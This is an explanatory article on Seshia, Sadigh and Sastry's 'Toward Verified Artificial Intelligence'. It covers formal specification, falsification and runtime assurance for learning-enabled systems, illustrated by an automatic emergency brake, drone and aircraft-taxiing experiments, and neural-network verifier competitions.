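# "Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence" by Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry

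## What the article asks and how it reached its 2022 form

"Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence" is an article on how engineers could prove, or at least support with mathematical evidence, that an AI system does what it should. The computer scientists Sanjit Seshia and Shankar Sastry of the University of California, Berkeley, and Dorsa Sadigh of Stanford University published it in July 2022 as a contributed article in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. They report no new experiment but lay out a research program that covers five obstacles to verifying AI systems and three principles for dealing with each.

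Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry call their goal "verified AI", meaning AI systems with "strong, ideally provable, assurances of correctness" relative to mathematically stated requirements.

### Formal methods in brief

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry approach that goal through formal methods, a branch of computer science that treats programs and circuits as mathematical objects and proves things about them. In slides from 2021, Seshia sorts the field by the questions what, why and how. Specification states what a system must or must not do. Verification shows why the system meets or fails to meet that specification. Synthesis concerns how to build a system that meets it from the start.

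Several kinds of software do the proving. A model checker explores the states that a model of the system can reach and looks for one that violates the requirement. A theorem prover checks each step of a mathematical proof and can fill in some steps itself. A satisfiability (SAT) solver takes a formula with true-or-false variables and either finds values that make it true or shows that none exist. An SMT solver also handles numbers and arithmetic. To verify a system with either solver, an engineer writes a formula that means "the system runs for twenty steps and violates the requirement". Any values the solver finds describe a failing run. If it shows that none exist, the system cannot violate the requirement in a run of that length.

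Chip designers routinely use these tools. A well-known success in software is seL4, an operating system core that researchers checked mathematically against a formal specification. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) cites it as providing a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations.

### The question a verifier answers

Formal verification starts from three inputs: a model of the system, S; a model of its environment, E; and the property that the system should have, Φ. The question is whether S, operating in E, satisfies Φ. In symbols:

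S ∥ E ⊨ Φ

The double bar means that S and E run together, and the sign just before Φ means "satisfies". Each run of the combined system produces a trace, a record of how its variables change over time. Φ defines which traces are acceptable, and the answer is "yes" only if every trace that S and E can produce together is acceptable.

The two answers therefore require very different amounts of work. A single bad trace is enough for a "no", and the verifier normally returns that trace as a counterexample, which engineers can replay to find the fault. A "yes" covers every possible run, including those nobody thought to test, and some tools attach a proof. But the "yes" applies only to S and E, which are models, so it doesn't cover anything on a real road that E leaves out.

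The authors use "formal methods" broadly, for any technique that draws on some aspect of formal specification, verification or synthesis. This includes testing in a simulator if a formal specification guides it. In an earlier version of the article, *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2017), they acknowledge that such methods rely on best-effort searches for violations and that some people prefer to call them "semi-formal". This breadth affects how much a reader should infer from the word "verified". A directed search for counterexamples, called falsification, can show that a system violates its specification but cannot by itself prove that it never will. An engineer who runs such a search over ten thousand simulated scenarios and finds no violation has used a formal method in the authors' sense, but has not proved that the system meets its specification.

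### An emergency brake as the running example

"Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence" illustrates its ideas with an automatic emergency brake that Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia introduced in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (2017). A camera on the car takes pictures of the road. A neural network, a program trained on example images rather than given hand-written rules, decides whether each picture shows an obstacle. A controller uses the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle to set the brakes and the accelerator. The car then slows down or keeps going, which changes what the camera sees next. Engineers call this feedback a closed loop, and call systems that join computation to physical processes cyber-physical systems.

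The property Φ is a minimum distance. In the original example it was 5 meters from the obstacle ahead. A year later Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, used 2 meters and wrote the requirement as

G<sub>[0,T]</sub> ( ‖x<sub>ego</sub> − x<sub>obs</sub>‖ ≥ 2 )

Here x<sub>ego</sub> is the position of the car with the brake (the "ego vehicle"), x<sub>obs</sub> is the position of the obstacle, and the bars give the distance between them. G, for "globally", means "at every moment", here from time 0 to time T. The notation belongs to signal temporal logic, a language for statements about quantities that change over time. The formula contains nothing about neural networks or pictures. If the gap shrinks to 1.9 meters for a tenth of a second, the run violates Φ and its trace is a counterexample.

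The boundary between the system S and the environment E is partly a matter of choice. In the 2018 paper, S consists of the network and the controller, and E is everything else, including the car's engine and brakes. The 2022 article groups the vehicle and the camera with the braking system. Its environment consists of other road users, objects, and people inside the car, such as the driver.

None of the three inputs is easy to write down for this brake. The environment, E, is difficult because nobody knows in advance how many road users the car will meet or of what kind, let alone how each will behave. The traditional approach is to let the environment do anything within stated limits. This works for a device driver, which interacts with the rest of the computer through a well-defined interface, but it works badly on a road. If the other cars may do almost anything, one of them can always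 cause a crash, and the verifier produces a flood of counterexamples that are useless for judging the brake.

S is difficult because of the network. A color picture of 1000 by 600 pixels consists of 1.8 million numbers, each with 256 possible values, so there are 256 to the power of 1.8 million possible pictures, a number with more than four million digits. The network receives a continuous stream of such pictures. The networks used for this example have up to 60 million parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts.

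Φ is harder to write than it looks. In 2017 Seshia and colleagues expected a minimum distance to be "straightforward" to specify, but by 2022 they warned of "many nuances". For instance, a rule that a car must stay 2 meters from every object would forbid ordinary parking. The requirement for the network itself is harder still. Stating mathematically that the network recognizes pedestrians correctly would require defining a pedestrian in terms of pixels, which they consider extremely difficult, if not impossible.

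Even given all three inputs, Dreossi and colleagues did not expect a proof for models like theirs, which combine highly nonlinear physics with components the analyst cannot see into. Their procedure searches for counterexamples until it finds one or the computing budget runs out. The article's main example therefore uses a kind of formal method that can show that a system is unsafe but not that it is safe.

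### From white paper to magazine article

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry published the first version of the article in July 2016, in response to a call for white papers from an exploratory workshop on safety and control for AI that Carnegie Mellon University had held that June. AI safety researchers were already discussing verification. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, from February 2016, lists it as a research area and suggests building AI systems from separate modules, so that guarantees about the modules combine into a guarantee about the whole system. That plan is hard to apply to the emergency brake, because nobody can write the guarantee for the module that recognizes pedestrians.

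The authors revised the paper in October 2017 and again in 2020 before the magazine version came out. The 2016 version listed five challenges: environment modeling, specification, the modeling of systems that learn, the generation of training data, and the scalability of verification. The 2017 revision combines the last two into a single challenge about "computational engines", the algorithms that do most of the computation in training, testing and verification. It also adds correct-by-construction design, which means building a system so that it meets its specification from the outset. Seshia's slides on cyber-physical systems, *Principles for Verified Learning Based CPS*, have the same arrangement under the heading "design for correctness". The five headings remained through 2022.

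The goal became more modest over the same years. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry first defined verified AI as the design of systems that are "provably correct" with respect to their requirements. The 2017 revision keeps that phrase in the abstract, but its introduction already refers to "strong, ideally provable" assurances. Only the weaker wording remains in 2022. The 2017 text also gives a good reason for the change. Verification of such systems is undecidable in most instances, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer in every case, and their environments are hard to model. Seshia and colleagues concluded that building AI systems correct by construction would be "difficult, if not impossible" in many settings, including autonomous driving. They wanted engineers to combine checks at the design stage with monitoring and recovery during operation.

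The principles grew from five to fifteen, but much of this growth came from splitting up the 2017 principles, each of which combined several ideas. The one on specification, for example, covered requirements for whole systems, numerical requirements and the inference of requirements from data, which are three separate principles in 2022. The clearest additions are semantic feature spaces, which describe a scene by meaningful variables such as positions and colors, and the inference of contracts for individual components.

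| Challenge | Principle | What it recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Environment modeling | Probabilistic formal modeling | Use probabilities where data support them; elsewhere allow any behavior within limits |
| | Introspective environment modeling | Work out from S which assumptions about E are enough to guarantee Φ, and monitor them |
| | Active data-driven modeling | Learn how people behave from expert templates, experiments and live observation |
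| Formal specification | System-level specification | State the requirement for the whole system first, then derive limits for its parts |
| | Hybrid quantitative-Boolean specification | Combine true-or-false requirements with numerical scores |
| | Specification mining | Infer requirements from data and demonstrations |
| Modeling learning systems | Automated abstraction | Replace the learned component with a simpler model that tools can analyze |
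| | Explanations and causality | Use learners that give reasons for their outputs |
| | Semantic feature spaces | Vary cars, colors and time of day instead of single pixels |
| Computational engines | Controlled randomization | Generate random data that obey constraints on legality, realism and distribution |
| | Quantitative semantic analysis | Treat verification as optimization over the semantic feature space |
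| | Inferred component contracts | Derive what each part must guarantee, and under which assumptions |
| Correct-by-construction design | Formal synthesis of learned components | Train a component against a specification, for instance with counterexamples |
| | Safe learning | Let the system learn only inside a precomputed safety envelope |
| | Runtime assurance | Monitor the system in operation and switch to a safe fallback |

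The authors also map which principles rely on which others. Runtime assurance, for example, relies on introspective modeling to identify which assumption about the road a monitor must watch so that it can hand control to a backup in time. It also needs a model of what nearby drivers are likely to do, which has to come from data. Analysis of the whole vehicle depends on abstraction and on compositional reasoning, in which engineers check the parts separately and combine the results. Compositional reasoning requires a specification of each part. Engineers may have to mine some specifications from data, while other parts could be synthesized to satisfy theirs.

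Because of these links, a strong result in one row of the table may provide little assurance if work on the rows it depends on is less advanced. Correct-by-construction design is the most affected. In 2017, Seshia and colleagues called it "perhaps the toughest challenge of all" because a full solution requires solving the other four. They still advised starting on it, because designing for verification may make the other four easier.

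The authors say that problems with autonomous and semi-autonomous systems largely shaped their views, because safety concerns are most acute there. They believe their ideas apply more broadly and intend them to cover AI systems in general, beyond neural networks or any one training method. They also present formal methods as one of several routes to trustworthy AI. The emergency brake example gives the broader claim only limited support, because its main requirement is a distance in meters that can be written in one line, and few uses of AI have a requirement like that. The article mentions language processing only to say that its correctness, like that of perception, is hard to formalize.

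## Modeling the environment and acting when the model fails

A car traveling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) needs 29 meters to stop if its software takes 0.2 seconds to react and its brakes slow it at 8 m/s². It covers 4 meters during the delay and 25 while braking. If the environment model E allows any behavior, a nearly stationary car in the next lane may pull out 10 meters ahead, and no emergency brake can prevent the crash. Such a model produces many useless counterexamples like this one. An engineer could forbid such maneuvers in the model, but then a "yes" from the verifier would not cover drivers who do pull out.

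In slides from 2021, Seshia suggests different methods depending on what engineers don't know about the environment. If they lack only numbers, such as how often drivers brake hard, they can use probabilities. If they don't know how other road users behave, they can learn models from data. For the most difficult case, when they don't even know which road users and objects will be present, Seshia proposes introspective environment modeling.

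### Probability where data support it

A Markov decision process combines probability with free choice. It consists of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each next state after each action. In a model of the emergency brake, a state might record the gap between the two cars and their speeds. A lane change by the driver ahead could be an action with no assigned probability, while the road's grip could be random. The verifier then calculates the highest crash probability that any sequence of choices can produce.

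The probabilities come from data and are uncertain too. In a convex Markov decision process, engineers give bounds for them instead of exact values, and the verifier uses the worst values within those bounds. For example, if the driver ahead has a 0.1% to 0.3% chance of braking hard in any given second, the chance of at least one hard stop in a minute is between 6% and 17%.

Nobody wants to write out such a model state by state for a street full of cars. Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2018), in *Scenic*, introduced a programming language for the purpose. A Scenic program describes a probability distribution over scenes, and a simulator turns each sampled scene into an image. This one describes a car ahead in the evening:

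```
ego = Car
other = Car offset by (-1, 1) @ (15, 45),
    facing (-10, 10) deg relative to roadDirection
param time = (18, 22) * 60
require[0.8] (distance to other) < 31
```

The first line places the ego vehicle at a random point on the road. The next two lines put another car 15 to 45 meters ahead, up to a meter to either side and within 10 degrees of the direction of the road. The time is between 6 and 10 p.m. The last line is a soft requirement that the other car be less than 31 meters away in at least 80% of scenes. Without the number in brackets, the requirement would apply to every scene. Scenic also rejects scenes in which cars overlap, unless the programmer allows overlap.

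Fremont and colleagues trained a car-detecting network on 4,000 general road scenes and tested it on images from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Its precision, the share of reported cars that were really there, was 83.1% on general scenes, 85.7% at noon in sunshine and 72.8% on rainy nights. Its recall, the share of real cars that it found, stayed between 92.6% and 94.3%. The extra errors on rainy nights were therefore mostly false detections, which in an emergency braking system would cause needless braking more than collisions.

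They also used Scenic to repair networks. A network trained on 5,000 images from an existing dataset did badly when one car partly hid another. Replacing 5% of those images with Scenic scenes of overlapping cars raised precision on such scenes from 62.8% to 68.9%, without lowering it on the original kind of image. In another test, they started from one image in which the network had mistaken one car for three. They varied the car's model, color, position and background in turn, and found that closeness to the camera was one of the main causes of the error. When they replaced a tenth of the training set with images of close cars, precision on general scenes rose from 82.9% to 87.4%, while recall fell by about one point. Blurring, cropping and flipping the original image, a standard way to create more training data, lowered precision to 78.7%.

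These gains are useful, but all the test images came from a game, and the researchers chose the distributions. A failure rate measured on Scenic scenes applies to real roads only to the extent that the program matches real traffic. Later work broadened Scenic's use. *A Customizable Dynamic Scenario Modeling and Data Generation Platform for Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes programs for behavior over time, such as a car that follows its lane until it is close enough to cut in, and *ScenicProver* (2025) is a framework for verifying, part by part, systems with learned components.

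### Generating data under exact constraints

An engineer who designs a dataset wants every scene to be legal, most scenes to resemble real traffic, and the whole set to be varied. *Control Improvisation* (2017) turns such wishes into three conditions on a random generator. If D(w) is the probability of generating item w, the conditions are:

- Hard constraint: Pr(w ∈ I) = 1. Every item belongs to I, the set of legal items.
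- Soft constraint: Pr(w ∈ A) ≥ 1 − ε. Most items also belong to A, a smaller set such as realistic scenes.
- Randomness: λ ≤ D(w) ≤ ρ for every w in I. No legal item appears too rarely or too often.

The conditions can conflict. Suppose 1,000 scenes are legal and 400 are realistic. An engineer wants 90% of the output to be realistic and no scene to appear more than 0.2% of the time. The 400 realistic scenes can then make up at most 80% of the output, so no generator can meet both conditions. Raising the limit to 0.25% solves the problem. *Reactive Control Improvisation* (2018) covers generators that respond to an opponent, and requires the conditions to hold whatever the opponent does. Such a generator could simulate a driver who reacts to the car under test.

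The guarantee covers the data, not the network trained on them. In 2022 Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry wrote that the theory was still in its infancy.

### Models of human drivers

To model people, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry recommend that experts first choose the form of the model. For example, they might assume that a driver balances speed against distance from the car ahead. Experiments with volunteers in driving simulators then provide the model's parameters, and the car updates the model as it observes the actual driver. Researchers have built driver models from simulator data that were useful for verifying and controlling autonomous vehicles.

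Such models are weaker evidence than a model of the brakes. They depend on the quality of the data and on which features the experts chose, and volunteers in a simulator face no real danger. "Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence" says that high assurance would require guarantees about how accurate the predictions are, and presents this as future work.

### Assumptions that the car can check

In introspective modeling, engineers analyze the car and work out what must be true of the road for the car to stay safe. The car then monitors that condition. For a stationary object, the calculation is short. With speed v, delay t, deceleration a and a safety margin m, the car must detect the object at a distance of at least

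d = vt + v²/(2a) + m

With the figures above and a margin of 2 meters, d is 4 + 25 + 2 = 31 meters. At this speed, therefore, the assumption to monitor is that the car can detect a stationary object 31 meters away. If fog cuts the detection distance to 22 meters, the assumption fails, and solving the same equation for v gives a safe speed of about 16.4 m/s (59 km/h). A car that continued at 20 m/s would still be moving at more than 10 m/s when it hit the object.

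*Introspective Environment Modeling* (Seshia, 2019) gives an example in which an autonomous car passes a line of five slow cars at 20 m/s, and any of them might change lanes. Seshia assumes a braking distance of 40 meters and concludes that the autonomous car is safe if the nearest car drifts sideways at less than 1 m/s and the next one at less than 0.5 m/s. The other three are too far ahead to matter. The autonomous car checks these speeds every few milliseconds with a laser sensor.

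The example also shows how easily people make mistakes in such reasoning. Seshia allows two seconds for the stop, but steady braking from 20 m/s over 40 meters takes four. That gives the neighbors longer to drift into the lane, so the limits should be stricter. Seshia calls the manual process "somewhat tedious" and wants algorithms to do it instead.

The formal task is to find an assumption Ψ such that S satisfies Ψ ⇒ Φ, meaning that Φ holds whenever Ψ does. Ψ should be as weak as possible, or the car would keep stopping unnecessarily. It must also take little computation to check and fail early enough to leave time to act.

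Seshia's algorithm treats driving as a game between the car and its environment. It maps every way the environment can force a violation, then selects moves that block them all at least T steps in advance. In a small test, a car on a road of ten squares had to keep a second car in view while a third could get in the way. The algorithm found three developments to watch for, each one step before a possible failure, so that the car could alert its driver, although one step is a short warning for a person. Seshia acknowledges that the method scales poorly, works only where dividing the road into squares makes sense, and uses a highly simplified model of the sensors.

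### Switching to a safe fallback

When an assumption fails, the car needs a safe fallback. Aircraft engineers have long used the Simplex design for this. It has an advanced controller that performs well but is unverified, a simpler controller verified to be safe, and a decision module that switches between them.

In *SOTER* (2018), Desai, Ghosh and colleagues built a programming framework for robots on this design and proved conditions under which the switching is safe. The decision module runs at a fixed interval, Δ. Each time, it computes every state the robot could reach within 2Δ under any commands, and if one is unsafe, the safe controller takes over. The check covers two intervals because the module won't run again for one interval, and the safe controller must still have time to act. Control returns to the advanced controller when the robot reaches a smaller region in which no command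 can lead to an unsafe state within 2Δ. Because the calculation allows for any command, the proof holds however the advanced controller works, even if it is a neural network.

Desai and colleagues tested SOTER on real drones and in simulation. A drone took 10 seconds to fly a short course with the advanced controller alone, but that controller could cause collisions. The course took 24 seconds with the safe controller alone and 14 seconds with SOTER. They then simulated 104 hours of patrol flights over a city, covering about 1,505 kilometers. The advanced controller was in charge more than 96% of the time. The safe controller took over and averted a possible failure 109 times, but the drone crashed 34 times. In every crash, the decision module had switched correctly, but the safe controller did not run in time.

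The researchers expect a real-time operating system to prevent such crashes, but their conclusion that "safety is ensured" is stronger than their results support. If the two counts don't overlap, the protection failed in about a quarter of the dangerous situations. The proof assumes that the safe controller runs on schedule, which was false for the software in the experiment, so the crashes don't refute it. The case study also assumed that every obstacle was stationary and known in advance, that there was no wind, and that the drone's estimates of its own state were accurate within bounds. *SOTER on ROS* (Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues, 2020) later extended the tests to several robots in simulation.

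Engineers can also compute a safety envelope before operation and let a system learn inside it. For the emergency brake, the envelope consists of all combinations of speed and distance that satisfy the braking formula. A learned controller may adjust the car's speed freely until the car reaches the edge of the envelope, where verified braking takes over. This protects against a bad controller but not against bad perception, because the envelope is defined by the true distance and the car has only an estimate. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* describes a way to monitor a system for unsafe behavior and use that behavior to correct its neural controller, even when the system's equations of motion are unknown.

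### Learning when to distrust a network

No equation predicts when a neural network will misread an image, but a monitor can learn from simulations the conditions under which a system can operate safely. Engineers call these conditions the system's operational design domain. In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) trained such a monitor for TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that uses camera images to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft is from the runway centerline. They ran 500 simulations and recorded when the aircraft strayed more than 2.5 meters from the centerline. They then trained a decision tree, a sequence of simple tests, to predict these deviations several time steps ahead.

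The first monitor used the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's starting position. It raised alarms mainly on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's own shadow caused errors in the network's output. But in many simulations the aircraft still left the runway, near the markers 1,000 feet along it. Long skid marks hid the centerline there, and the monitor had no data on them. Once the researchers added this variable, a new monitor switched to a backup controller that imitated a human pilot, and switched back when the marks ended.

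Torfah and colleagues consider a fully correct monitor unrealistic. They accept both false alarms and missed dangers but train the monitor to err on the side of false alarms. They also suggest searching for runs in which the monitor fails and using these counterexamples to improve it.

### Variables that nobody identified

In the simulator, the researchers could see that the aircraft kept leaving the runway and look for the reason. On a real runway, the first sign of a missing variable might be an accident. The braking formula has the same weakness because it leaves out the road's grip. On a wet road that allows a deceleration of only 5 m/s², the car needs 46 meters to stop, but a monitor that checks only the 31-meter assumption raises no alarm. Designers can add a check for grip only if they realize that it matters.

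Some known variables are also hard to measure. If a car's sensors detect no object, the road may be clear or fog may be hiding something, and the readings can be the same. The car has to infer its detection distance, for instance from how far away it can still make out lane markings. The perception system can also be wrong. In one simulation in Seshia's 2021 slides, a car's perception system read a distance of 30 meters as 14.5, and a monitor that relied on that reading would have had the wrong distance too.

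"Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence" proposes stating assumptions about sensor readings instead of listing everything on the road. This is sound only if a system that meets its requirement according to the sensors also meets it in reality, which depends on an accurate sensor model. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry expect sensors to be easier to model because there are far fewer types of sensor than possible environments. That is reasonable, but a camera's performance depends on fog, glare, dirt and shadows, so an engineer can still leave out a relevant part of the environment when modeling the sensor.

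Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry conceded in 2022 that engineers don't know all the variables of the environment, let alone have sensors for them, and that some environments will always lack a provable guarantee. They considered extracting monitorable assumptions feasible in simple cases but not yet practical. They said runtime assurance worked only for specific classes of systems or required people to design the monitors and fallbacks by hand.

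More recent assessments are similar. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, notes that formal methods typically assume complete and accurate models, and recommends monitoring as a complement. But monitors that predict violations must meet strict time limits and keep working when conditions change, and Ferrando lists both as open problems. Zheng, Baruah and Thompson (2026), in *LLM-Guided Synthesis, Testing, and Verification of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, report on a March 2026 research meeting and write that the field still lacks suitable modeling abstractions. At that meeting, Zheng presented a method that uses language models to extract requirements from traffic rules and accident reports and generate test scenarios from them. Accident reports could point engineers to variables they had overlooked, but only after those variables had contributed to an accident.

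## Specifying and verifying systems with learned components

Even with a perfect model of the road, engineers could not write a requirement for the emergency brake's detector, because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry note that the same would be true of a hand-programmed detector. They suggest first specifying how the whole car should behave, using quantities such as the distance between two vehicles, and then working out what that requires of the detector.

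The car in the earlier example travels at 20 m/s and needs 31 meters to stop with a 2-meter margin, so its detector must report a stationary vehicle by the time it is 31 meters away. A detector that normally does so at 35 meters can miss the vehicle for 0.2 seconds without consequences, because the car takes that long to travel the extra 4 meters. The derivation shows when an error matters and how long the car can tolerate it. The resulting requirement is usable and doesn't mention pixels, but it still relies on the word "vehicle", and the derivation doesn't show which images contain one. A simulator can supply that information because it placed every object in the scene. On a real road, people have to label the images, and their labels substitute for a definition of "vehicle".

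### Requirements that come from data

Jeannette Wing puts data into the verification question itself. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, writes the traditional question as E, M ⊨ P, with M for the system and P for the property. For a machine-learned model she proposes

D, M ⊨ P

where D stands for data. It includes the data for training and testing, but also the unseen data that the model will encounter in use. M is now the learned model itself, and P is a property such as robustness or fairness, whereas Seshia and colleagues state Φ for the whole car.

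Engineers must therefore describe images that nobody has taken yet, for instance as a probability distribution D. Wing wants proofs to cover only the distributions that arise in the real world, since a model doesn't have to work for any others. She acknowledges that specifying those distributions can become circular. If a dataset contains no snow and its designers expect future images to resemble it, D will omit snow too, and a proof based on D won't reveal the omission. She suggests checking D separately with statistical methods, or starting with a description simple enough for people to inspect and then refining it.

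One of her examples supports the system-level approach by showing that the right answer depends on the task as well as the image. A network that recognizes cars on the road should ignore a dent in a door, but a network that inspects new cars at a factory should not.

Specification mining infers a requirement from examples. An engineer might choose the template "the gap is always at least c meters" and have an algorithm find the largest c that fits a set of recorded drives. If the smallest gaps in four drives were 3.1, 2.4, 2.8 and 4.0 meters, c would be 2.4. A fifth drive with a gap of 1.1 meters would lower c to 1.1, so one careless driver can weaken the requirement. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry also recommend mining specifications for perception. They think these often need not be exact or readable by people. Such specifications are easier to obtain, but it is harder to notice what the data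 left out.

### Scoring how close a run comes to failure

If the requirement is "always keep a gap of at least 2 meters", a gap of 1.9 meters and a crash both simply count as violations. Signal temporal logic can also give each run a score, called its robustness. For this requirement, the score is the smallest gap in meters minus 2, so a run with a smallest gap of 3.5 meters scores +1.5, and one with a smallest gap of 1.2 meters scores −0.8. A run satisfies the requirement if its score is positive and violates it if its score is negative. For longer formulas, Dreossi and colleagues reverse the sign for "not", take the lower of two scores for "and", and take the lowest score over time for "always".

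A search program can use scores to choose which scene to test next. If one scene scores +1.5 and a slightly darker one scores +0.9, the program can try an even darker one. Falsification then means minimizing the score until it drops below zero.

When a formula combines different quantities, the result depends on the units. Suppose a run meets the distance requirement with 1.5 meters to spare and a limit on harsh braking with 0.3 m/s² to spare. "And" returns the smaller margin, 0.3, but if the engineer measures distance in kilometers, it returns 0.0015. Engineers therefore have to choose sensible scales. They may also want some requirements to outrank others, and Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry mention "rulebooks" that arrange requirements in a hierarchy.

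### Searching scenes instead of pixels

Dreossi and colleagues varied only the car's position across the road, its distance, and the brightness of the picture, instead of searching over the 1.8 million numbers in a picture. Ten values for each variable give 1,000 scenes to test. The three variables form a semantic feature space, and a renderer turns each point in it into a picture for the network.

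This space is smaller and also produces more useful counterexamples. An attack on individual pixels can fool a network with a pattern that would hardly ever occur on a road. A dark scene with a car in the middle of the road could occur any evening, and engineers can respond by collecting more images like it. The scene also includes a distance, so they can simulate the brakes and check whether the error causes a crash. But the search covers only the three chosen variables, so it would miss failures caused by rain.

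The researchers also simplified the networks. They tested two well-known image classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3, on 1,000 scenes and fitted a simple function to the results to predict whether the network would detect the car. On 300 new scenes, its predictions differed from AlexNet's results 8.7% of the time and from Inception-v3's 17.3% of the time, which is accurate enough to guide a search but not to support a proof.

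### Finding failures of the emergency brake

Dreossi and colleagues then combined these ideas in a simulation. The car started at up to 40 mph and up to 60 meters from a stationary vehicle, and was required to avoid a collision. Radar measured distances up to 30 meters, and the camera network was used to detect obstacles farther away.

They first simulated the car with a perfect network to find the starting conditions that lead to a crash regardless of the network. They then assumed a network that is always wrong to find the conditions that are safe regardless of the network. The remaining conditions formed a "region of uncertainty", in which the car is safe with a perfect network but crashes with one that is always wrong. They searched for misclassified pictures only in this region and ran the complete system on them.

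At 25 mph and 40 meters, AlexNet missed a car in a dark picture and the run scored −24.60. If the score is read as a distance, the simulated car ended up almost 25 meters beyond the obstacle. At 27 mph and 45 meters, the score was −23.86 when the obstacle was in the middle of the road, but +9.09 when it was at the side, where AlexNet recognized it. Other errors were harmless. For example, Inception-v3 missed a car less than 5 meters away, but the brake relied on radar at that range. A test of the network alone would have counted all these errors equally.

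In another simulation, the network had to detect cows. It was 95% accurate on its validation images, but most of the misclassified images that the search found led to a collision.

The derivation from the whole car to the detector therefore shows where the network must be right, but a user had to link each distance to a position in the picture by hand, and the picture generator determined which images contained a car. Turning the search into a proof would require a verifier for the two simplified systems and a method that covers the entire region of uncertainty.

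### Testing and retraining a taxiing aircraft

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) applied this kind of search to TaxiNet, the Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the runway centerline. They used VerifAI, a toolkit that selects scenes, runs them in a simulator and scores the results. Boeing wanted the aircraft to stay within 1.5 meters of the centerline. Because many runs began up to 8 meters away, the aircraft had 10 seconds to get within that limit and then had to stay there until the 30-second run ended. The researchers varied the aircraft's position along and across the runway, its heading, the clouds, the rain and the time of day.

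In more than 4,000 random runs, the aircraft met the requirement 55.2% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time. It did badly in dim early-morning light, at an intersection with another runway, and on clear afternoons. The researchers suspected that the aircraft's shadow caused the afternoon problems, and the irregular results disappeared when they turned off shadows in the simulator. They then repeated failed runs using the true position instead of the network's estimate. All of these runs succeeded, so the fault lay in the network rather than the steering.

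They retrained the network on new datasets of the same size as the original:

| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| New random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| New scenes spread evenly over the conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| New scenes with more from the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement came from more varied data. In a separate experiment, Fremont and colleagues took the network trained on new random scenes and trained it further with 20% more images. It met the requirement in 85% of runs with additional random scenes, 82% with scenes that resembled known failures, which was no better than before, and 73% with images of the intersection alone.

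These results bear on one of Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry's proposals for building systems that are correct by construction, which is to pair a learning algorithm with a falsifier. The falsifier finds counterexamples, the algorithm learns from them, and the cycle repeats. The TaxiNet experiments cover only one round, but they suggest that adding counterexamples to a dataset can upset its balance and make the network worse elsewhere. The TaxiNet researchers say that a 14% failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, although TaxiNet was only a prototype.

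They had originally varied a tire mark on the runway as well, but dropped it because its effect seemed negligible. Yet in the later study by Torfah and colleagues, skid marks caused the runway departures. The marks and the versions of the network may have differed between the studies, but an engineer who relied on the earlier result would have left out a variable that mattered.

### What neural-network verifiers can handle

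Falsification can't show that a network has no failures, but a neural-network verifier can show that the output meets a given condition whenever each input number stays within a given range. A typical question is whether a picture keeps its label if each pixel changes by no more than a small amount.

Leading verifiers calculate the range of values each neuron can take, layer by layer. If a neuron computes 2x − y, with x between 1 and 1.2 and y between 0.5 and 1, its result lies between 1 and 1.9. If the final ranges exclude every wrong label, the verifier has proved the property for all pictures in the input range. Often the ranges are too wide to prove or disprove the property, because the calculation ignores some of the ways neurons' values depend on each other. The verifier then splits the problem into smaller cases, and their number can grow very quickly.

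*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 such tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck came second, with 3,108 solved. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

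The largest network had 138 million parameters, more than twice as many as the networks in the braking experiments, but only 18 problems involved it, and some of them changed only one pixel. Networks with more complicated designs were much smaller. The vision transformers, a type of network now common in image recognition, had two or three layers and labeled only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. An object detector received images of 52 by 52 pixels, and its designers had replaced its main part with a much smaller network. One set of problems varied a camera's position, which is a meaningful change, but by distances such as a hundredth of a millimeter.

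Another set is closer to the emergency brake example. One network generates pictures of a vehicle at a given distance, and a second network estimates the distance from each picture. The combined network's five inputs are the distance and four numbers that control the rest of the scene. A verifier can therefore check every scene in a small part of a semantic feature space, rather than only a sample. The proof covers only generated pictures, which are at most 64 by 64 pixels, so its value for a real camera depends on how realistic those pictures are.

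Verifiers can also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues recorded one incorrect answer or missing counterexample for the winner and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. They would like every tool to eventually supply a proof that another program can check. *Formal Methods for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviewed 46 studies and found that scalability and a lack of real-world validation remain problems across the field.

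### Contracts between components

No current verifier can analyze a camera, a large network, a controller and a moving car in a single proof. Contracts allow engineers to divide the work. A contract consists of an assumption and a guarantee, and a component satisfies it if the guarantee holds whenever the assumption does. The emergency brake might have three:

- Perception: in stated conditions, the reported distance is within 1 meter of the true one.
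- Controller: if the reported distance is below a threshold, it orders full braking.
- Brakes: full braking slows the car by at least 8 m/s².

If the contracts together imply the minimum distance, engineers can check each component separately. After retraining the network, they need to recheck only perception.

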